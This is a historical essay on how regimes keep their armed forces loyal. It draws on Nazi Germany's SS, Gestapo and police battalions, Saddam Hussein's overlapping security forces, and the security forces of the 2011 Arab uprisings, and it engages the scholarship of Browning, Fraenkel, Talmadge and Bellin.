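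Between 30 June and 2 July 1934, SS men shot Röhm and most of the SA's other leaders. The army supplied weapons and transport. The museum estimates that about 100 people died, 90 of whom scholars have identified by name, although another of its pages gives 150 to 200. The SS also killed conservatives and two generals, including the former chancellor Kurt von Schleicher. The army's leaders accepted even these killings, and on 3 July the cabinet passed a law declaring all the killings legal.

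The army kept its side of the bargain a month later. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, it supported Hitler in merging the presidency with his own office. Its leaders also wrote a new oath in which every soldier swore unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name, whereas soldiers of the republic had sworn loyalty to its constitution. In early 1938 Hitler removed the war minister, Werner von Blomberg, who had married a former prostitute. He also removed the army's commander, Werner von Fritsch, whom the Gestapo, the secret police, had falsely accused of homosexuality. Hitler then took direct command of the armed forces.

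### The SS from bodyguard to field army

The SS (Schutzstaffel, or Protection Squad) gained most from the purge. It had begun in 1925 as Hitler's personal guard and was formally part of the SA. When Himmler took command in January 1929 it had a few hundred men, according to The Holocaust Chronicle, and by the spring of 1934 it had more than 50,000. Hitler made it independent of the SA on 20 July 1934. By the end of that year it controlled the political police and the concentration camps, and by 1937 Himmler had brought every police force in Germany under the SS.

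Himmler mostly took over existing police forces. The Gestapo kept many career detectives who had served the republic. Heinrich Müller, its chief from 1939, had pursued Nazis as well as Communists as a Munich police officer before 1933. Himmler changed who gave the orders and who got promoted, which was much quicker than training new policemen.

The SS also used the camps as a business. From 1938 its companies used prisoners to quarry stone and make bricks for Hitler's building projects, and during the war it hired prisoners out to arms manufacturers. Himmler wanted his own arms factories inside the camps. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, preferred to send prisoners to existing plants, because moving machinery would interrupt production. Hitler sided with Speer in September 1942 but promised the SS a small share of the weapons the prisoners made. By January 1945 the SS held more than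 700,000 people in the camps.

The SS needed those weapons for its own army. Hitler had promised the generals in 1934 that they would command the only armed force in the country, but that autumn the war ministry agreed to let the SS keep a few armed regiments. These grew into the Waffen-SS, which had nearly 600,000 men by the middle of 1944, while the army still had several million.

The Waffen-SS competed with the army for men and equipment. The armed forces controlled conscription and limited how many young Germans the SS could have, so SS recruiters turned to German-speaking minorities in eastern Europe and then to other foreigners. About half of the men who served in the Waffen-SS came from outside Germany. Its best armoured divisions received new tanks early, while most army infantry divisions still used horses to pull their guns. Army commanders complained that young men who would have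 made good army sergeants were serving as ordinary soldiers in the SS. Many of the later Waffen-SS divisions were weak, and some barely existed except on paper.

Göring, who commanded the air force, did something similar on a smaller scale. When the army ran short of men in Russia in 1942 and asked for his surplus ground staff, he formed them into about twenty infantry divisions of his own. Their officers knew little about fighting on land, and the divisions suffered heavy losses. The army eventually took over what remained.

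The Waffen-SS was also badly placed to protect Hitler from the army. Nearly all its strong divisions were at the front, fighting under army commanders, so it failed Quinlivan's test of nearness.

### Party offices and the Gestapo

The Nazis needed Germany's existing officials to run the country, so they started by frightening them. The *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service* of 7 April 1933 let the government discharge officials "even when there are no grounds for such action under existing law" (translation by German History in Documents and Images). The government could use it against officials it considered politically unreliable and, under the "Aryan clause", against Jews. The clause spared Jews who had joined the service before the First World War or fought in it, according to the University of Oregon's edition of the law. Anyone dismissed under these provisions with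 less than ten years' service got no pension. By most estimates the law removed only 1 or 2 percent of officials, with heavier losses at the top of the Prussian administration. Those who stayed had seen that the government could dismiss them too, and many hurried to join the party.

Hitler also let party offices duplicate the ministries' work. Joachim von Ribbentrop ran a foreign policy bureau across the street from the Foreign Ministry and negotiated a naval agreement with Britain in 1935. From 1936 Göring directed rearmament through his own Four-Year Plan office, and the economics minister, Hjalmar Schacht, resigned in 1937. Regional party leaders interfered with provincial administration or ran it themselves.

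Fraenkel gives examples of this in practice. When an appeal court asked Berlin's chief prosecutor whether the seizure of some trade union property was still in force, he said he would have to ask the legal department of the German Labour Front, a party organisation. A party press official dismissed a newspaper editor who had a contract until 1940, and a court refused to award the editor his salary. A Berlin labour court decided it did not matter whether Hitler had signed an order as head of the party or of the state, because his name was enough.

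The duplication wasted time and staff, and officials in rival offices spent much of their effort obstructing one another. It also made each office dependent on Hitler, who alone could settle their disputes. Historians disagree about whether he intended this. Karl Dietrich Bracher saw a deliberate policy of divide and rule, while Hans Mommsen thought that Hitler avoided decisions and that the duplication grew without a plan.

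The Gestapo went further than the other offices and escaped legal control altogether. In October 1934 the Supreme Administrative Court of Prussia, the largest German state, still claimed the right to review political police measures. By May 1935 the court had accepted that it could not review the Gestapo's own acts, though it would still hear complaints about ordinary policemen who worked for the Gestapo.

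A Prussian law of February 1936 removed most of the remaining court review of the Gestapo. According to Fraenkel, the law was meant to exempt the Gestapo's "orders and affairs", but a printer's error changed this to "orders in affairs" of the Gestapo, which also covered other officials who dealt with political matters. On 1 March the party's newspaper attacked the court as reactionary. Less than three weeks later, the court used the wider wording to reject an appeal by a missionary whom a district magistrate had expelled from his area. The same judges had recently ruled that the police could not expel a group of Gypsies, because the law on freedom of movement did not allow it. Both expulsions were illegal under ordinary law, but the judges treated only the missionary's as political.

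### Fraenkel's "dual state"

Ernst Fraenkel was a Jewish labour lawyer who could keep practising in Berlin until 1938 because he had fought in the First World War. He won cases under laws that were still in force, but the Gestapo then set the results aside. In *The Origins of the Nazi Dual State of Arbitrary Power*, Morris traces Fraenkel's theory to one such case, that of a client named Delatowsky.

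In Fraenkel's theory, Germany had two states at once. In the "normative state", courts and offices applied laws, old and new, to contracts, property, building permits and birth certificates. In the "prerogative state", the Gestapo and the party did whatever they thought politically useful. Officials had to assume that the law applied until someone with political power decided it did not, and any subject could be called political. Fraenkel notes that a citizen could still contest the seizure of fortune-telling cards and an astrological magazine, but not of a papal letter.

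The case of the mayor of Eutin, a small town, shows how the two worked together. The authorities first planned to prosecute him for misconduct, which would have required them to prove it. Instead, in July 1933, they put him in "protective custody" and threatened to send him to a concentration camp. Eleven days later he signed away his salary and agreed to pay 3,000 marks for damaging the town's reputation, though German law recognized no such debt. The agreement stated that he had signed of his own free will. When he later sued, the interior minister took the case away from the courts.

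Fraenkel thought the prerogative state left so much alone because businesses could not plan without enforceable contracts and secure property, and Hitler needed business for rearmament. Werner Best, the Gestapo's legal adviser, agreed that much government activity should follow rules, so that people useful to the regime could predict it. Jews could not count on this protection, and any other German could lose it.

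Fraenkel's account stops at the outbreak of war in 1939, and he relied heavily on published judgments because interviewing people was too dangerous. Morris stresses that the two halves of the state did not stay separate, since the Gestapo led and the courts gradually adapted the law to what it was doing. The regime's worst crimes also needed the normative state's clerks as well as the Gestapo, so the two halves did not divide decent officials from Nazis. Tax offices seized the property of deported Jews under regulations, and railway officials timetabled the deportation trains and billed the SS per passenger.

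### Reserve Police Battalion 101

In July 1942 the SS in the Lublin district of occupied Poland wanted to kill most of the 1,800 Jews in the village of Józefów. It could not send them to the Sobibor death camp because the railway line was out of use. Odilo Globocnik, the SS leader responsible, had orders but few men to carry them out, so he relied on battalions of German police and on Ukrainians, Latvians and Lithuanians recruited from prisoner-of-war camps. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning 1991) reconstructs what one police battalion did, using interrogations of 210 former members conducted in the 1960s and early 1970s.

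Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 500 men, most of them from Hamburg. Their average age was 39, and the army thought them too old for the front. More than 60 percent came from the working class, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was a career policeman whom the SS had never admitted.

On the morning of 13 July, Trapp, in tears, told the men to select the young male Jews for a labour camp and shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people. He then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out. One man did, and his captain berated him until Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve others, less than 3 percent of the battalion, then stepped forward.

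A lieutenant had asked for different duties the day before. Later, other men asked a sergeant for guard duty, hid among the trucks or deliberately missed. Several shot one or more people and then said that they could not go on. Most of the shooters continued until dusk. Browning's *Ordinary Men* estimates that perhaps 10 percent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 percent, did not become killers.

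The men who refused suffered little for it. The lieutenant said he would take no part in actions against Jews without an explicit order. Trapp protected the lieutenant, who went home to Hamburg that November and was later promoted. Another man got extra guard duty and no promotion. Officers sometimes assigned a reluctant man to a firing squad out of spite, but Browning found no grave punishments in this battalion.

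These men were giving evidence in a criminal investigation, so they had every reason to claim that they had no choice, and many said they had not heard Trapp's offer. That incentive to deny the offer makes the testimony of those who remembered it more credible. Browning knows of no other commander who made such an open offer, so he does not treat Józefów as typical. But he thinks it significant that, despite the offer, the battalion killed the people it had orders to kill.

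Browning explains this mainly by conformity and ambition. One man had not wanted his comrades to think him a coward. Two of those who held back said they had businesses at home and did not care about promotion. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, rejected this account in his 1996 book *Hitler's Willing Executioners*. According to Frydel's *Ordinary Men?*, Goldhagen attributed the killing to a single cause, a deep-rooted German "eliminationist antisemitism", and critics more generally have said that Browning plays down ideology. Later scholars have looked for a position between the two.

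The interrogations cannot settle the question because the investigators hardly asked about antisemitism and the men hardly mentioned it. Browning admits this could mean that it mattered little or that it mattered too much to discuss. A man who confessed to hating Jews would also have strengthened the case against himself, because German law counts base motives towards a charge of murder. Goldhagen's explanation fits the few who accepted Trapp's offer, but it accounts less well for the bitterness and distress of many who turned it down. Neither historian thinks that fear of punishment made the men shoot.

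Refusal on this scale did not stop the killing, because there was always someone else to do it. At another massacre, a witness quoted in Klee's *Pushed to their psychological limits* felt ill after firing about five times. A soldier took the carbine from him and replaced him in the firing squad, and others laughed at him.

### Strain on the shooters and the move to gas

Some SS leaders worried more about the men who obeyed. Special units had been shooting Jews in the occupied Soviet Union since June 1941. The Jewish Virtual Library's *The Einsatzgruppen* reports that Himmler became aware of the strain on the killers in mid-August and then ordered experiments with other methods of killing. Lifton writes in *The Nazi Doctors* that the SS general Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski told Himmler after a shooting that the men in the squad were finished for life and would become "neurotics or savages".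 Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, also gave the shooters' mental state as a reason for using gas.

Such testimony calls for caution, because men responsible for mass murder had an interest in presenting themselves as its victims. Strain on the shooters was also only one of several reasons for the move to gas. The Jewish Museum in Prague says gas vans were first used to murder patients under the "euthanasia" programme, before the mass shootings, and that Himmler later promoted them to relieve the killing squads. The Jewish Virtual Library says the SS and police had too few men to kill so many people quickly by shooting.

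The gas vans did not remove the strain on the men. August Becker, an SS officer who inspected the vans, reported in May 1942 that some units made their own men unload the bodies, and he warned of "immense psychological injuries", in the translation published by PHDN. The death camps in Poland needed very few Germans. At the camps Globocnik controlled, men recruited from Soviet prisoners of war outnumbered the German staff by about four to one. But someone still had to force people out of their homes and onto the trains, and Battalion 101 spent much of the following months doing so. Browning found that its men spoke of these round-ups with detachment, because they had usually left the worst violence to the foreign auxiliaries. Dividing the work reduced reluctance at least as much as the gas did, which matters for the idea that automation could get around human reluctance.

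### The plot of 20 July 1944

Two years after Józefów, a group of army officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the government. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg was chief of staff of the Replacement Army, which trained recruits and commanded the troops inside Germany. On 20 July 1944 he left a bomb under the table at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia and flew back to Berlin. The conspirators planned to use Valkyrie, an existing plan for putting down unrest by groups such as foreign forced labourers. They announced in their orders that Hitler was dead and that party leaders were trying to seize power, so that troops who knew nothing of the plot would arrest the SS, believing they were defending the state.

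The army's guard battalion in Berlin, under Major Otto Ernst Remer, sealed off the government quarter that afternoon as ordered. Remer then went to see Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, whom he was supposed to arrest. The conspirators had not cut Goebbels's telephone line, so Goebbels called Hitler's headquarters and handed the receiver to Remer, who recognised Hitler's voice. Hitler told him to crush the revolt, and Remer turned his troops against the conspirators. Officers inside the army's Berlin headquarters had also begun to resist them, and a firing squad shot Stauffenberg shortly after midnight.

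The SS, the parallel force that was supposed to protect the regime, did little to stop the coup in its first hours. In Berlin, Hitler relied instead on a regular army battalion. In Paris, the military governor, Carl-Heinrich von Stülpnagel, had his soldiers arrest more than a thousand SS and security police, who put up almost no resistance. He released them only when it became clear that Hitler was alive.

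The oath that the generals had written in 1934 probably helped Hitler. Many officers who despised him by 1944 still felt bound by it while he lived, which is one reason the conspirators thought they had to kill him rather than arrest him. Remer had obeyed the army's chain of command until he learned that Hitler, to whom he had sworn obedience, was alive. The coup might well have gone further if the bomb had killed Hitler or if the telephone had not been working.

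That same day Hitler gave Himmler command of the Replacement Army, which put the SS in control of the troops inside Germany. A decade earlier, the generals had demanded the destruction of the SA so that no party force could replace them.

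## Saddam Hussein's overlapping armies in Iraq

Saddam Hussein, president of Iraq from 1979 to 2003, kept his most trusted troops in and around Baghdad and stationed most of the regular army near the borders. Hitler, by contrast, had sent his best SS divisions to the front, where they could not protect him from his own officers. Iraqi officers had launched seven coups between 1936 and 1941 and had overthrown the monarchy in 1958. In February 1963 officers helped the Baath Party, an Arab nationalist movement, take power, and that November other officers overthrew it. The party returned through another coup in July 1968. Two weeks later it removed the soldiers who had helped it, and Saddam, who had run its underground security apparatus, escorted one of them away at gunpoint to become ambassador to Morocco.

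Saddam had never been a soldier and had failed the entrance exam for the military academy. Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, quotes a general who recalled that Saddam compared the army to a pet tiger and thought only the army could conspire against him. He still needed the army because he faced Kurdish rebels in the north and Iran, which had three times Iraq's population, to the east.

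### The forces around Baghdad

By the late 1990s, rebel troops marching on Baghdad from the border would have had to get past several forces that did not take orders from the army. Quinlivan gives the strengths of the first three below.

| Force | Usual position | Strength | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular army | Borders and invasion routes | 18 divisions | Fighting foreign armies and Kurdish rebels |
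| Republican Guard | Approaches to Baghdad | 6 divisions | Stopping an army revolt, leading major offensives |
| Special Republican Guard | Inside Baghdad | 4 brigades | Protecting Saddam, if necessary from the Republican Guard |
| Fedayeen Saddam | Cities across the country | Tens of thousands of irregulars | Crushing unrest |

President Abd al-Salam Arif formed the Republican Guard in the 1960s to protect his palace. Under Saddam it reported directly to him, bypassing the defence ministry. It grew so much during the war with Iran (1980–1988) that it became a possible threat itself, so Saddam put a smaller force, the Special Republican Guard, between it and himself. Talmadge dates the smaller force to the last years of that war, while Quinlivan dates it to the months after the Gulf War of 1991. Both say Saddam picked its men from the older Guard.

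The Baath Party's militia, the Popular Army, reached perhaps 650,000 members during the war with Iran. Its soldiers usually had about two months' training, and many units collapsed when the Iranians attacked. In the mid-1990s, Saddam's son Uday founded another militia, the Fedayeen Saddam, made up of lightly armed young men.

Several intelligence services watched all these forces. They had multiplied after 1973, when Nazim Kzar, the party's only security chief, nearly carried out a coup but failed because of poor organisation and a lack of political support. The Military Security Service had about 5,000 people, enough to place agents at every level of the army. The Special Security Organisation, which Saddam's younger son Qusay ran in the 1990s, watched the Republican Guard and the other services.

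### Family, tribe and region

Saddam gave the posts closest to him to relatives, then to other members of his tribe, the al-Bu Nasir, and to men from his home town of Tikrit. He made a cousin defence minister and married two of his daughters to important officials. The Baath Party officially opposed tribalism, and in 1976 it banned public figures from using names that showed their tribe or birthplace, which helped hide how many of them came from Tikrit. But the party kept files on every member's tribe, and Saddam used them to decide whom to promote and whom to sideline.

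Like Asad's Alawites, the groups Saddam trusted were too small to fill an army. According to Quinlivan's figures, Saddam's tribe made up 0.1 percent of Iraq's population, and Sunni Arabs, the minority it belonged to, made up 20 percent. In 1988, when Iraq had 17 million people, the tribe would have had about 2,400 men aged 20 to 39, too few for a full brigade. There would have been about 470,000 Sunni Arab men of that age. The regular army had 805,000 soldiers in 1987, so Saddam had to arm large numbers of men he did not trust, and he kept them away from the capital.

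The Republican Guard also came to recruit beyond Tikrit. From 1982 it took men from other tribes, especially the Jubbur, and later it drafted college students. During Iraq's occupation of Kuwait, the Washington Institute, an American think tank, estimated that the Guard had about 150,000 men. Tikritis were still overrepresented among its officers, but less than before it expanded. The Guard paid better than the army and took mainly college and high school graduates. After 1991 Saddam also turned to the tribal sheikhs, who swore loyalty on behalf of their tribes and ran local militias for him.

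### How the layers stopped plots

As Quinlivan argues, the parallel forces meant that any plot had to be larger, which made it easier to discover. Officers at headquarters could plan and even start a coup, but they had no troops to defend it. So according to a second Washington Institute analysis, only a coup based on Republican Guard units had a real chance of success. Saddam paid their men well and had them watched closely.

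He also moved commanders between units so often that they could not build a following among their men, and he restricted social contact between senior officers. In 1996 Iraqi agents infiltrated a plot that the CIA was supporting through exiles in Jordan and arrested more than a hundred officers, including some from the Republican Guard.

Other measures made it dangerous for his followers to abandon him. In July 1979, days after becoming president, he accused dozens of senior party members of treason in front of their colleagues. He then handed pistols to some of those he had spared and made them join in the executions. Members of the security services had tortured and killed so many people that they could expect no mercy from a new government. When Kurdish rebels captured a prison in 1991, none of the 300 secret policemen and guards defending it survived. This complicity let Saddam keep his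 followers loyal with smaller rewards, because they could expect little from his opponents except revenge.

### Fighting Iran under tight controls

Talmadge compares how rulers interfere in military promotion, training, command and the flow of information. She argues that the form of the interference matters more than the amount. Saddam controlled his army closely throughout the war with Iran, but in 1986 he began to use this control for a different purpose, at least in the Republican Guard. This allows a comparison of the same army under the same ruler before and after the change.

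When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, Saddam was still running the army mainly to prevent a coup. He had promoted lieutenant colonels straight to major general and given them divisions to command. In a conversation recorded that year, a division commander told him that a capable officer had missed a promotion only because he did not belong to the party. Saddam approved the promotion only after a long discussion of whether the man could be trusted.

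Very few officers had trained abroad with the Soviet weapons Iraq was buying, because Saddam feared they would return as communists. Commanders hesitated to attack or retreat without permission from Baghdad. A general explained after Saddam's fall that an officer who admitted to losses risked execution, so he hid them even though this meant he would get no reinforcements.

Iraq attacked with about 2,750 tanks, while Iran had some 500 in working order after its revolution and the purges that followed. In places the Iraqis outnumbered the Iranians by six to one. They still needed four weeks to take Khorramshahr, a city of 70,000 people whose defenders had little more than rifles, grenades and petrol bombs. Iraqi troops had not trained for street fighting, so Saddam had to send a Republican Guard brigade and a special forces brigade, which trained for it hurriedly before joining the attack.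 Iraq suffered about 8,000 casualties taking the city, and the Guard brigade then returned to Baghdad.

Iraqi forces often failed at basic tasks. Artillery crews set their fuses wrongly, tank crews could not hit targets while moving, and the air force and the army fought almost separately. But army engineers got an entire armoured division across a river at night. Talmadge suggests that Saddam may have tolerated skill at building bridges because it was much less useful in a coup than skill at manoeuvring tanks. The contrast counts against the idea that Iraq was simply too poor or badly educated to produce good soldiers.

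By December 1980 Saddam had given up advancing. Iran recovered most of its lost territory by the middle of 1982, capturing about 45,000 Iraqis. It then invaded Iraq, and the war became a stalemate.

### What changed after 1986

Saddam loosened some of the controls in 1982, when he began to promote officers who had fought well, though he also had as many as 300 senior officers executed for poor performance. The larger change came after Iran captured the Faw peninsula, at the southern tip of Iraq, in early 1986. In meetings in July 1986 and March 1987, his generals persuaded him that Iraq would never win by staying on the defensive, and that the Republican Guard could not attack unless he ran it differently.

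Saddam put a general who had succeeded in battle in command of the Guard, removed incompetent friends and relatives, and searched the army for its best officers. A commander had told him in March 1987 that each battalion needed at least a month of training. Guard units now left the front to practise on full-size copies of the Iranian positions, first in small groups and then as whole corps. Some firing ranges ran day and night, and the work was so hard that many officers tried to avoid serving in the Guard.

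Saddam also stopped directing every operation from his palace. He recalled many of the political officers who had reported on commanders, let officers keep their posts longer, and allowed the services to plan together. The Guard grew from about seven brigades in 1986 to between 25 and 28 by the end of the war.

In 1988 Iraq launched five offensives, the first of which retook Faw in less than two days. Within a few months it had driven the Iranians out of nearly all the land they had taken since 1982. Iran accepted a ceasefire that August on much the same terms it had been refusing for six years.

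Iran's exhaustion, some intelligence from the United States and the large-scale use of poison gas also helped Iraq in 1988. Talmadge's case rests on timing and on differences between units. Iraq had used gas since 1983 without breaking the stalemate, and its wealth, population and culture were the same in 1988 as in 1980. If the danger from Iran had been enough to produce a better army, the improvement should have come in 1982. Her comparison between the Guard and the rest of the army is less conclusive, because Saddam moved the best officers into the Guard, which would have improved it even if he had changed nothing else. The historian Kenneth Pollack also stresses that the offensives closely followed a script, which suggests that junior officers still did not improvise much.

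In a later article, *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (2013), Talmadge argues that Saddam made the reforms because by 1986 he feared an Iranian victory more than a coup. McMahon and Slantchev's model suggests that his generals may have made the same calculation, since anyone who overthrew him would have had to fight Iran next. Saddam also took precautions against a coup. He gave other troops the job of guarding him in Baghdad, tightened his hold on the civilian government, and dismissed much of the Guard's successful leadership as soon as the war ended. *The Dictator's Army*, the book that grew out of Talmadge's thesis, argues more generally that authoritarian regimes under serious threat of a coup tend to waste their military power.

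### Kuwait and the uprisings of 1991

The Guard led the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq's chief of staff at the time later said it did so without his knowledge. When a US-led coalition attacked in early 1991, Guard units in the south suffered heavy losses and achieved little, although much of the force escaped. Saddam kept other Guard troops near Baghdad throughout, and coalition aircraft do not seem to have attacked them.

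Soldiers retreating from Kuwait rebelled around Basra in March, and people in the mainly Shia south joined them. Many foreign observers had instead expected the defeated army to overthrow Saddam. The revolt spread from Basra to Karbala, just south of Baghdad, in six days, while the Kurds rose in the north. In Baghdad the police stayed at their posts, the government kept handing out food, and nobody rebelled. The Republican Guard then crushed both uprisings, and the government's forces killed tens of thousands of people by most estimates.

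Rebels had killed officials, security men they had captured, and their families, which may have frightened waverers into supporting the government. Paine expects soldiers to defend a ruler when, as here, his fall would destroy them too. The troops were also much better armed than the rebels, so their victory does not show how they would have treated a peaceful crowd.

### The invasion of 2003

After US-led forces overthrew Saddam in 2003, American military researchers interviewed dozens of his former commanders and ministers and studied thousands of captured documents for the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006). The defeated generals had a motive to blame Saddam, but their complaints about poor training and dishonest reports match what officers wrote or told him in the 1980s, when complaining was dangerous.

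Saddam still considered a coup the greatest danger to him even as American troops gathered in Kuwait. He had survived several coup attempts during the 1990s, at least one by members of the Republican Guard. He responded by creating more separate forces, so that no group of officers could control enough of them to overthrow him. He restricted the movement of units and forbade rigorous exercises, because troops on manoeuvres might march on the palace. He also restricted contact between commanders, which made it harder for them to plot but also harder for neighbouring units to plan a battle together.

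Saddam also thought the Americans would not risk the casualties of an advance on Baghdad. Few of his advisers would correct him, since he usually punished people who brought bad news. When he produced a defense plan that made no military sense, nearly all his generals praised it.

Once fighting began, commanders at the front reported one success after another. Foreign journalists laughed at the information minister, Mohammed Saeed al-Sahaf, when he announced on 31 March that Iraqi fighters had pushed the enemy back into the desert. The researchers concluded that he was largely repeating what Iraq's leaders were hearing. The Fedayeen were dying by the thousand in attacks on American columns. But because American troops had bypassed most of the southern cities, party officials there could believe that the Fedayeen had driven the Americans off.

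Saddam acted on this false picture. As the Americans prepared to advance through the Karbala Gap, a narrow approach to Baghdad from the south-west, he decided the main attack would come from Jordan and ordered troops to face that way. Aircraft destroyed many of them as they moved, and the men left at the gap had no time to prepare positions that could hold for more than a couple of hours. Most of the regular army went home. None of Saddam's overlapping forces could prevent this kind of refusal, because soldiers could leave without conspiring or reaching Baghdad.

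### What the layers bought

Saddam survived eight years of war with Iran, defeat in Kuwait, two large uprisings and twelve years of international sanctions. No coup against him succeeded, although Iraqi officers had repeatedly overthrown earlier governments. This is strong evidence that the overlapping armies served his main aim of staying in power, though oil money and terror also helped.

A better army probably would not have saved Saddam in 2003 either. Raad Hamdani, a Republican Guard corps commander, had proposed fighting in the cities, where American technology would count for less. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis judged that his plan would have caused many more American casualties but probably not changed the outcome. Coup-proofing did the most military harm in 1980, when Iraq had a large advantage over a disorganised Iran and could not use it. The long war that followed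 killed at least 105,000 Iraqis, and the debts it left were one of Saddam's reasons for seizing Kuwait.

Saudi Arabia's rulers used the same methods with less harm to their military. They gave their best weapons to the regular units on the frontier, whereas Saddam equipped the Republican Guard first. They also kept both the army and the National Guard small. In the late 1990s each had about eight brigades, and despite many proposals the government had expanded neither after the Gulf War. Quinlivan thinks the government may have feared what a more widely recruited army might do. The monarchy still took precautions, such as limiting the fuel in air force planes on training flights so that they could not fly far. It could manage with a small army partly because it had a powerful ally. When Iraqi troops reached the Saudi border in August 1990, King Fahd invited in American forces, which numbered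 more than 500,000 by the time the war began.

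## Which forces fired on crowds in the Arab uprisings and in Iran

Most of Saddam Hussein's regular army went home in 2003 rather than fight an invader. When mass protests broke out in half a dozen Arab states in 2011, their rulers needed men who would fire on fellow citizens, most of them unarmed. These rulers had prepared mainly for coups. According to Bou Nassif's *Endgames*, coups had seemed the greater threat because popular uprisings before 2011 had forced out Arab autocrats only in Sudan, in 1964 and 1985.

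### The uprisings of 2011

Police or a parallel force attacked protesters in all six countries below. The regular armies behaved very differently.

| Country | Who attacked protesters | Who held back or changed sides | What became of the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Police, including snipers | The army | Fled in January 2011 |
| Egypt | Police and hired thugs | The army | Gave way to the generals in February 2011 |
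| Bahrain | Police and army, both with foreign recruits | No known defections | Stayed in power |
| Libya | Khamis Brigade, other loyal units, some foreign fighters | Army units in the east | Died at rebel hands in October 2011 |
| Yemen | Forces under the president's relatives, plain-clothes gunmen | An armoured division and other whole units | Left office under a Gulf-brokered deal |
| Syria | Fourth Division, Republican Guard, intelligence services, shabiha militias | Tens of thousands of individual deserters | Held on until December 2024 |

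Tunisia's president, Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, had kept the army small and relied on a much larger police force. By mid-January 2011 the police had killed at least 78 people. On 13 January a video spread online that showed soldiers refusing to shoot and apparently shielding protesters from the police. Bellin, in *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, argues that the video persuaded people they could protest safely. More than 10,000 gathered in central Tunis the next day, too many for the police to contain, and Ben Ali left the country that evening. By then even part of his police had turned on him. The head of an elite unit had seized members of his wife's family at the airport.

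In Bellin's account, Tunisia's army commander, General Rachid Ammar, refused an order to fire on the crowds. According to later accounts, Ben Ali may never have given that order, in which case the army abandoned him without disobeying him.

In Egypt, crowds overwhelmed the police on 28 January, and President Hosni Mubarak sent in the army. Three days later a military spokesman said on state television that the protesters' demands were legitimate and promised that the army would not use force against the protesters. But soldiers did little when thugs working for the government attacked the crowd in Cairo's Tahrir Square for two days. On 11 February the generals took power.

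Egypt's forces soon proved willing to shoot civilians. In October 2011 soldiers killed more than twenty people at a mostly Christian demonstration in Cairo. In August 2013, after the army had overthrown an elected president, police with army support killed more than 800 of his supporters in one day. The generals had held back during the uprising in early 2011 because they saw little reason to shoot protesters for Mubarak.

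The 2011 uprisings largely bypassed the Arab monarchies (Yom and Gause 2012), but Bahrain was the exception. Its Sunni royal family rules a mostly Shia population and recruits many of its police and soldiers from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. These recruits have no relatives in the Shia villages, and they owe their jobs, and often their citizenship, to the king. The army fired on marchers in February. In mid-March, about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates entered Bahrain to help the government, and two days later Bahraini forces cleared the protesters' main camp.

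The Gulf force mostly guarded bases and other important sites, and the inquiry the king later commissioned found no evidence that it had abused protesters. Its arrival freed Bahraini units for the crackdown and showed anyone in those units who was thinking of changing sides that Saudi Arabia would not let the monarchy fall.

Muammar Gaddafi had taken power in Libya through a military coup, and he kept his regular army weak. He gave the best weapons to brigades under his sons, above all the 32nd Brigade, commanded by his son Khamis. Army units around the eastern city of Benghazi refused to fire on the protesters and joined them. The loyal brigades then recaptured one town after another and had reached the edge of Benghazi when French aircraft attacked them on 19 March. They had served Gaddafi well against both the crowds and the mutineers, and they would probably have taken the city if not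 for the foreign air campaign.

Rebels said Gaddafi had hired thousands of African mercenaries. United Nations investigators later confirmed that an organised group of Sudanese had fought for him, but many of the men rebels seized as mercenaries were migrant workers or dark-skinned Libyans. Some Tuareg soldiers who had served Gaddafi for years went home to Mali with their weapons after he fell and helped start a rebellion there in January 2012.

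President Ali Abdullah Saleh of Yemen had also given important commands to his son and nephews. On 18 March gunmen killed about 50 protesters in the capital. Three days later General Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar, who came from Saleh's own tribe and had been his closest military ally, took an armoured division over to the protesters. He had his own reasons to defect, because Saleh was preparing his son for the presidency, building up the son's Republican Guard and weakening the general's position.

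In Syria, Bashar al-Assad, who had succeeded his father Hafez in 2000, relied on the Fourth Division. It had grown out of Rifaat's old Defense Companies and in practice answered to Bashar's brother Maher. The Republican Guard, the intelligence services and the shabiha (mostly Alawite gangs and militiamen) also took part in the crackdown. These forces repeatedly shot at protesters, but the protesters kept returning to the streets.

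### Patronage, sect and rivalry

Bellin explains the differences mainly by how each army recruited and promoted its officers. Officers who rise on merit can imagine serving another government and may abandon a ruler who has become a liability. Those who owe their posts to kinship, sect or favours expect to fall with him, so they have more reason to shoot. Bellin also argues that soldiers are less willing to fire on a large, peaceful crowd of people like themselves, and that generals fear that ordering them to do so would break the army's discipline.

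Bellin's argument fits Tunisia well. Egypt is a harder case, because its army was professional but also ran businesses that prospered under Mubarak's protection, and Bellin accepts that it could have either defended him or stood aside. The businesses belonged to the army and did not depend on Mubarak personally, so the generals could expect to keep them under a new president. Paine's model predicts that an army in that position will stand aside. Yemen is clearer evidence against Bellin's argument, since its army split even though few armies had closer family ties to a president.

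Theodore McLauchlin had put more weight on ethnic recruitment in an article from the year before the uprisings. He argued that soldiers who serve for individual rewards keep asking whether the regime will last, so a rebellion can start a collapse because everyone expects one. Where a ruler favours one ethnic or religious group, soldiers outside it may desert, but those inside it know that the rebels will treat them as enemies whatever they do. Syria's army behaved much like this after 2011. In Yemen, though, the most damaging defector came from the favoured group.

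Bou Nassif agrees about ethnic ties and also predicts the effects of other kinds of coup-proofing. When a ruler buys off only his generals, junior officers gain nothing and may sympathise with the crowd. Counterbalancing the army with a favoured police force or militia protects the ruler against coups, but it gives army officers a shared resentment of that force and makes them more likely to abandon him in an uprising. This would help explain why Tunisia's army did not rescue a president who had favoured the police.

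Bou Nassif partly disagrees with Sheena Greitens, who holds that no ruler can build a force suited to controlling both his elite and the public. He thinks some methods can do both, and that rulers could get men to kill protesters wherever there was already hostility between the two groups that the rulers could exploit.

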